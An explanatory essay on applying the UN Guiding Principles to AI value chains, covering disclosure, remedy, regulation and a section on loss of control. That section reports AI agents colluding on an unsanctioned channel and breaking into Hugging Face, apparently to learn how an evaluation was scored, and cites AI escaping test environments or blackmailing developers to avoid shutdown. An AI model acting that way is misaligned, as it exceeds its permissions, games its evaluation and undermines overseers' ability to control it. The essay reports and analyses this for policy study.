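Every company should be ready to explain how it addresses its human rights impacts, particularly when affected people raise concerns. Under Principle 21, companies with a risk of severe impacts should also report formally. They should give enough information for outsiders to judge whether their response is adequate, without endangering anyone or breaching legitimate commercial confidentiality.

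BSR's *Aligning Transparency and Disclosure Practices with Human Rights Responsibilities* finds that foundation model developers have the most advanced disclosure practices in the value chain. They publish standard documents, such as system cards and model cards, that describe what a system or model can do and how to use it safely. These documents don't automatically satisfy Principle 21. A model card stating that the model "refuses sexual content" would not let a reader judge the developer's response to the risk. The developer would do better to publish how often the filter failed in tests and what it did about the failures, while withholding the exact requests that got past the filter.

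### Providing remedy

Under Principle 22, a company that finds it has caused or contributed to a harm should provide remedy or cooperate in providing it. The commentary lists compensation, apologies, rehabilitation and guarantees that the harm will not happen again. Companies can set up their own complaints procedures but should not use them to keep people out of court. If a crime is suspected, the company will usually need to cooperate with the judicial system.

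Companies in a long value chain can blame one another. BSR therefore recommends that, when remedy requires several companies to work together, a single point of contact coordinate it and keep the victims informed.

In the illustration, the app maker is the natural contact for the colleague, who may be able to identify the app but probably doesn't know which model it uses. She should be able to complain without opening an account. The app maker should delete her photograph and the image from its systems, close the man's account, preserve evidence for the police and compensate her. If the model developer contributed to the harm, it should help compensate her and correct the model.

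The arrangement works badly if the app maker is anonymous or closes down. A developer that contributed to the harm would still owe the woman a remedy. If the developer was only directly linked to the harm, the Guiding Principles would not require it to pay her anything, and she would have to pursue the man or the app maker through the courts.

### How the work divides along the value chain

The UN B-Tech Project gives one reason to begin with foundation model developers, which is that other companies can build on their findings. BSR adds others. Retraining a model is expensive, so a developer that accepts a dataset full of private information may have to live with the consequences for some time. Developers also buy directly from data suppliers and can insist on better practices.

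BSR also notes that because most uses are unknown during development, comprehensive mitigation at the foundation model "may not be possible or appropriate". Stopping a chatbot from producing hate speech, for example, may require a supplier to clean its data, the model developer to adjust the model, and the company behind the chatbot to update its safety filters. These tasks fall to different companies unless one company has several roles, as OpenAI does as a data supplier, model developer and deployer.

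A deployer contributes knowledge of the setting and may be the only company in contact with the people affected. In its 2025 report, the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights confirmed that businesses remain responsible when they use AI that someone else developed. It also found that many had bought and deployed systems without adequate ways to identify and prevent harm, partly because the necessary expertise is often spread across several teams.

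Some deployers also deny that the responsibility is theirs. The Working Group cites Spain's national football league, which was fined for using biometric identification in stadiums, allegedly without first carrying out a data protection impact assessment. The league replied that it was not responsible for processing the biometric data. The Working Group's report is mainly about AI built for specific tasks, but a company that rents a general-purpose model could make the same argument more easily, since it knows less about how the model works.

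More recent guidance largely rules out such arguments. *Digital and Emerging Technologies and Human Rights* (2026), a guide from the UN Global Compact, the UN's corporate responsibility initiative, assigns responsibility to users, supply chain companies and distributors as well as developers and deployers. An app store that offered the image app would therefore need to carry out its own due diligence.

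### Company practice in 2023 and after

B-Tech's November 2023 announcement lists its overview of company practice, *Responsible AI and Human Rights*, but does not summarise the findings. In the September 2023 statement on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's site, B-Tech wrote that technology companies were increasingly using the Guiding Principles to identify, assess and mitigate the human rights impacts of their products, including AI. It cited the Google and Microsoft assessments as examples.

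BSR carried out the Google assessment in 2019, four years before the paper, and notes in its impact assessment guide that only an executive summary is public. It is less clear how much of Microsoft's assessment is public. BSR cites it as a published human rights assessment in its value chain assessment, but says in the impact assessment guide, from the same month, that no company's standalone assessment of AI had been published in full. Perhaps Microsoft released only part of the work. Either way, the two examples are weak evidence about the later steps, because a company can commission a good assessment and then not act on it.

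By February 2025, BSR was reporting that some companies that design or deploy AI had principles, model evaluations, risk assessments and technical safeguards, but that many of these measures did not adequately include human rights or left them out entirely. BSR based this on desk research, interviews across the value chain and its own unpublished assessments of generative AI products. Its members include Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, which gives it a close view of the industry, but outsiders cannot check the unpublished assessments.

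The shortage of public assessments also makes it harder for smaller companies to learn the method. BSR published its value chain assessment in full partly to give them an example, but that assessment covers generative AI in general. Companies can still read very little about how a competitor assessed a particular model, what it found and what it changed as a result.

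## Whether the framework is enough

People who dispute B-Tech's argument mostly accept that AI companies should carry out human rights due diligence. They disagree about how much it can achieve and what governments would have to add.

The OECD's position is close to B-Tech's. According to Research ICT Africa, the OECD said at the Geneva panel of July 2026 that the Guiding Principles and similar standards already give companies the due diligence framework they need, and that the problem is inconsistent implementation and enforcement. If that is right, governments would gain little from another set of principles and should focus on getting companies to follow the existing ones.

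Pacharapan Roehrl proposes keeping the existing standards and adding new rights for the public. The proposal, in the United Nations brief of May 2024, borrows from the Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty on environmental decisions that gives individuals and civil society groups the right to get information, to have a say in decisions before governments carry them out, and to complain if a government denies them either. Roehrl argues that the convention has worked well for fast-changing biotechnology, and wants a similar one for AI and other large digital projects.

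Suppose a city plans to use a language model to screen applications for housing benefit. Under the Guiding Principles, the supplier should consult the people it may harm, but a tenant can't force it to. Under an Aarhus-style treaty, she could ask the city for its test results before the system went live, object to the plan, and go to court if the city refused to answer. A treaty that followed Aarhus closely would work mainly through governments, so it would help her less against a private developer whose documents no public authority holds.

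Other groups want governments to ban some things altogether. In September 2025, campaigners launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which lists more than 300 prominent figures and 90 organisations as supporters. They asked governments to agree on international limits by the end of 2026.

On 29 September 2026, civil society groups demanded an immediate global moratorium on developing, deploying and selling "frontier AI". Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* gives the number of signatories in its title. They define frontier AI as advanced or autonomous models that could cause severe or widespread harm to humans. The statement, which appears in Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026), sets five conditions for lifting the moratorium:

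- independent assessors certify advanced models before release, including their containment and shutdown mechanisms;
- companies disclose what they spend on safety, along with serious incidents and failed tests;
- companies have a legal duty to carry out human rights and environmental due diligence, with civil and criminal liability for the companies and their executives;
- governments prohibit systems with capabilities that nobody can reliably control;
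- governments strictly control AI in critical sectors, including health and finance.

Even the call for a halt therefore includes due diligence as a legal duty. The moratorium would be hard to apply without some such process, because the signatories define frontier AI by the harm a model could cause, and someone would have to investigate a model to decide whether it is covered.

### Acting without compulsion

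The case for compulsory rules rests largely on how companies have behaved under a voluntary standard. Amnesty International's US section and the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre studied investors in generative AI, to whom the Guiding Principles also apply, for Amnesty's *Silicon Shadows* (2023). The study covered the ten largest venture capital funds and the two largest start-up accelerators (firms that fund and advise very young companies) that had invested in generative AI. All twelve were American, including Sequoia Capital, Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator.

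The researchers read what each firm had published about human rights. They wrote to its general counsel or another senior partner on 23 May 2023 to ask about its due diligence, and wrote again on 9 November with their findings. No firm answered either letter. From the public material, the researchers found that:

- three of the twelve mentioned a commitment to considering responsible technology in their investments;
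- one made an explicit commitment to human rights;
- one helped the companies it funded with responsible technology, and two more were setting up such help;
- one stated that it carried out due diligence on human rights issues when choosing its investments and its own backers.

The researchers acknowledge that some firms may do more than they publish, so the last figure includes only firms that say they carry out due diligence. The study also ended shortly before B-Tech released the foundational paper, so it can't show whether the paper changed anything. It does show that, twelve years after the Human Rights Council endorsed the Guiding Principles, they had little visible effect on a group of investors with influence over young AI companies.

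When a news outlet or civil society group publicly accuses a company of harming human rights, the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre invites the company to respond. The Centre's *Accusations and actions* analyses more than 700 such invitations to over 300 technology companies between January 2013 and December 2023. The companies answered 48% of them, a lower rate than in clothing, natural resources or agriculture. The rate fell from 57% in 2018 to 40% in 2023, a period in which the Centre also contacted more companies.

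Companies that had made some public commitment answered more often, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre:

| Companies | Share of requests answered |
|---|---|
| Members of the UN Global Compact | 65% |
| With a human rights policy | 62% |
| Members of the Global Network Initiative | 60% |
| With transparency reports | 54% |
| With a business code of conduct | 44% |
| Members of neither initiative | 37% |
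| With no code, policy or transparency report | 36% |

This pattern gives some support to the case for voluntary standards, but companies that already cared about their reputation may have been more likely both to adopt a policy and to answer letters. Membership of a voluntary group doesn't guarantee that a company will answer either. Apple, which belonged to B-Tech's company group in 2021, answered none of the 13 requests it received over the decade.

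Answering a letter is also much easier than fixing a problem, yet few companies answered in a smaller and more recent case. Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Tech companies respond to allegations of gender-based harm* lists 11 companies that the Centre and a partner asked to comment on a July 2025 report. Only Samsung and Foxconn commented.

B-Tech can reply that it asks states to regulate as part of the smart mix, so it never proposed to rely on companies' goodwill. The low response rates count against leaving the Guiding Principles to companies rather than against a law that requires due diligence. The Resource Centre itself draws this conclusion from its figures. It argues that mandatory due diligence would oblige companies to keep up with the risks of their own products, whereas a government that regulates one issue at a time usually acts after the harm is done.

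That reply depends on states doing their part, and their record is poor. Sanchez-Graells, in *UN WG on business and human rights' report on AI procurement*, quotes the UN Working Group's finding that states are buying and deploying AI largely "without adequate safeguards", such as human rights impact assessments. A government that doesn't assess the systems it buys is unlikely to be strict with the companies that sell them. Sanchez-Graells concludes that legislators need to be far more decisive.

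There has been some movement towards binding rules. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights notes that the EU's AI Act requires some public and private deployers to assess the impact on fundamental rights. UN News (2025) reports that in November 2025 Volker Türk pointed to recent rulings in Brazil, the United Kingdom, the United States, Thailand and Colombia that companies can be held accountable for human rights abuses. These rulings concerned companies' operations, supply chains or environmental practices, so they help a person harmed by a chatbot only indirectly. Türk also reaffirmed his support for negotiations on a legally binding instrument, according to UN Bahrain.

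Türk was blunter in an open letter of 14 September 2026, calling voluntary self-regulation by frontier AI companies "nowhere near sufficient". Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026) reports that he asked the states hosting these companies to require human rights due diligence and the reporting of serious incidents, and to verify what the companies' AI can do. He also urged China and the United States to align their approaches so that neither would weaken its rules to attract or protect its own developers.

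Two days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay calling for companies to take the time needed for adequate safeguards, with third-party evaluation. Leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed. Türk welcomed the proposal but wanted governments to act as well. The signatories of the moratorium call were more skeptical of such statements, writing that companies return to accelerated development after each warning. The executives' agreement is better evidence of willingness than twelve unanswered letters, but it is only a statement of intent.

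### Foreseeing the uses of a general-purpose model

A legal duty to assess a model would achieve little if its developer couldn't predict how people would use it. Uses of a general-purpose model are harder to predict than uses of a brake pad, because the model's customers may include hospitals, games studios and fraudsters. Roehrl argues that AI's harms are hard to address fully through existing regulation or self-regulation because they keep changing.

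A developer can still learn something without predicting every use. It can foresee that some people will use its model for fraud, and test how readily the model writes a convincing fake message from a bank. It probably can't foresee which bank the fraudsters will imitate or how they will find their victims, but its safeguards may work without that information.

The response to harms that nobody expected is to keep checking for them after release. In its June 2026 report, OHCHR asks states to do the same, according to CADE's *UN rights office calls for stronger human rights checks on AI systems*. One of OHCHR's reasons, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre, is that errors become harder to detect and correct as automated decisions become normal.

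There is little evidence on how well developers foresee harm, and the UN Working Group's 2025 report does not directly cover development. A good test would compare a developer's assessment from before a model's release with the harms people reported a year later. Outsiders can rarely do this because companies publish so little of their assessments.

Continuing assessment also works only if the developer can still act when it discovers a harm, and it may not be able to if its first mistake is irreversible. The Institute for Human Rights and Business warns of "systemic, cross-border, and potentially irreversible" risks from AI in its *Submission to the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

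### Large-scale harm and loss of control

The taxonomy sorts risks by the right they threaten, and none of its ten headings covers people's ability to control an AI system or switch it off. This gap matters less for harms that are unusual only in their scale. Supporters of the Global Call for AI Red Lines fear engineered pandemics, widespread disinformation and mass unemployment, among other things. These threaten rights already on the list, including freedom from physical harm, access to information and work, and the number of people affected is already one of the measures of severity.

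Loss of control is harder to fit into the framework because it is a way for harm to come about, and it may be well under way before anyone suffers. In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation by OpenAI. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated in August 2026 and found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI was supposed to have isolated from one another, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored.

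In some ways the Guiding Principles handle this case well. OpenAI was running the agents itself, with no customer or user in between, so it would struggle to argue that it was only directly linked to any resulting harm. It most likely caused that harm and would owe a remedy.

The list of rights is less useful for judging how serious the incident was. A break-in may affect a company's property and, if it exposes personal data, people's privacy. An assessor who looked only at these harms might rank the incident below a popular app for making sexual images of real people. But OHCHR was worried about what could happen next. The Nightly's *UN rights chief Volker Turk warns artificial intelligence could pose ‘existential risk’* cites a spokeswoman who said the incident suggested that AI capabilities were advancing faster than safeguards. She said failures of powerful AI systems could disrupt critical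 infrastructure and democratic institutions.

Due diligence covers potential harms as well as actual ones, so an assessor could record the risk that similar agents will shut down a hospital's computers. Under the Guiding Principles, she would treat this risk as severe because patients could die. She would need security engineers and people who evaluate AI models to determine how likely a shutdown is, how to contain the agents, and which test result should stop the project, because the Principles don't cover these questions.

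Türk says human rights should still be the main measure. In his September letter, he wrote that unchecked AI development threatens the rights to life, food, privacy, health and security. Food and health have no headings of their own in the taxonomy, which suggests that a company should treat the ten groups as a starting point. OHCHR has also widened the process. In its June 2026 report, it tells states to look for systemic, group-based and cumulative harms, including indirect effects from multiple AI agents, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre.

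OHCHR's advice to states to hold back from high-risk deployments would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during a developer's test. Türk addressed the problem more directly in a speech to the Human Rights Council on 7 September 2026. *UN* (Raja, 2026), an article for the Third World Network, reports that Türk called for "cast-iron guarantees" on AI safety before it was too late. He asked countries that host AI or take part in its supply chains to agree on red lines, and stressed the need for independent verification and closer cooperation on security within the industry.

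Red lines and independent verification would both add to due diligence. A company that follows the Guiding Principles ranks harms and decides how to respond to each, whereas a red line would remove some options before the ranking begins. Independent verification would give someone other than the developer an informed opinion on whether the safeguards work.

Governments would still have to decide where to set limits. Türk told the Council that AI which escapes its testing environment, or blackmails developers to avoid being turned off, is "too powerful". If governments adopted a rule based on escape from testing environments, it would apply to existing systems, because OpenAI and Anthropic had both announced that their models had done this.

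### What followed the paper

The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights made the clearest documented use of B-Tech's work in later UN guidance in its May 2025 report (A/HRC/59/53). Drawing on more than 75 written submissions, the Working Group called the Guiding Principles "a compelling starting point" for states and businesses that buy or deploy AI. It cited B-Tech in three footnotes, one of which refers readers to the project for the responsibilities of technology companies. The footnotes link to B-Tech's web pages, so they show that the Working Group used the project but give little evidence of whether it used the 2023 paper.

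On 19 February 2026 the OECD published its Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI. The guidance resembles B-Tech's approach, but this is not evidence that B-Tech influenced it, since the OECD has its own guidelines for multinational enterprises. In *Manushya’s Statement on the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, written for a foundation that works with communities in Southeast Asia, Linis-Dinco (2026) argues that the OECD treats AI harms as "manageable business risks" and ignores deeper systems of extraction and labour exploitation. This objection also applies to B-Tech.

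Part of this criticism does not hold, at least under the Guiding Principles, because the risks a company must manage are risks to people. The part about deeper systems is harder to answer. A developer might check every data supplier and improve conditions at each one, while the industry continued to depend on cheap labour in poor countries. Roehrl also worries about market power, because a few companies with the most data can keep improving their models and pull further ahead. One company's due diligence is poorly suited to changing either problem, and governments would probably need to use labour and competition law as well.

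OHCHR's June 2026 report, A/HRC/62/33, treats human rights due diligence mainly as an obligation of states, with deep roots in general international law. Most Human Rights Council reports on digital technology treat it as a tool for companies, as García Salamanca explains in *State Obligations in the Digital Age*. The change gives critics of weak regulation a stronger argument, because a state's obligations, unlike a company's responsibility, are legally binding. The report also recommends a "smart mix", but that term is older than the foundational paper, so its use doesn't show that the paper influenced the report.

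B-Tech has continued its practical guidance, including a workstream with BSR on human rights due diligence in the design of AI products. The Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026) describes the workstream's launch in July 2026 at a meeting in Geneva, where 180 people also discussed red lines for AI.
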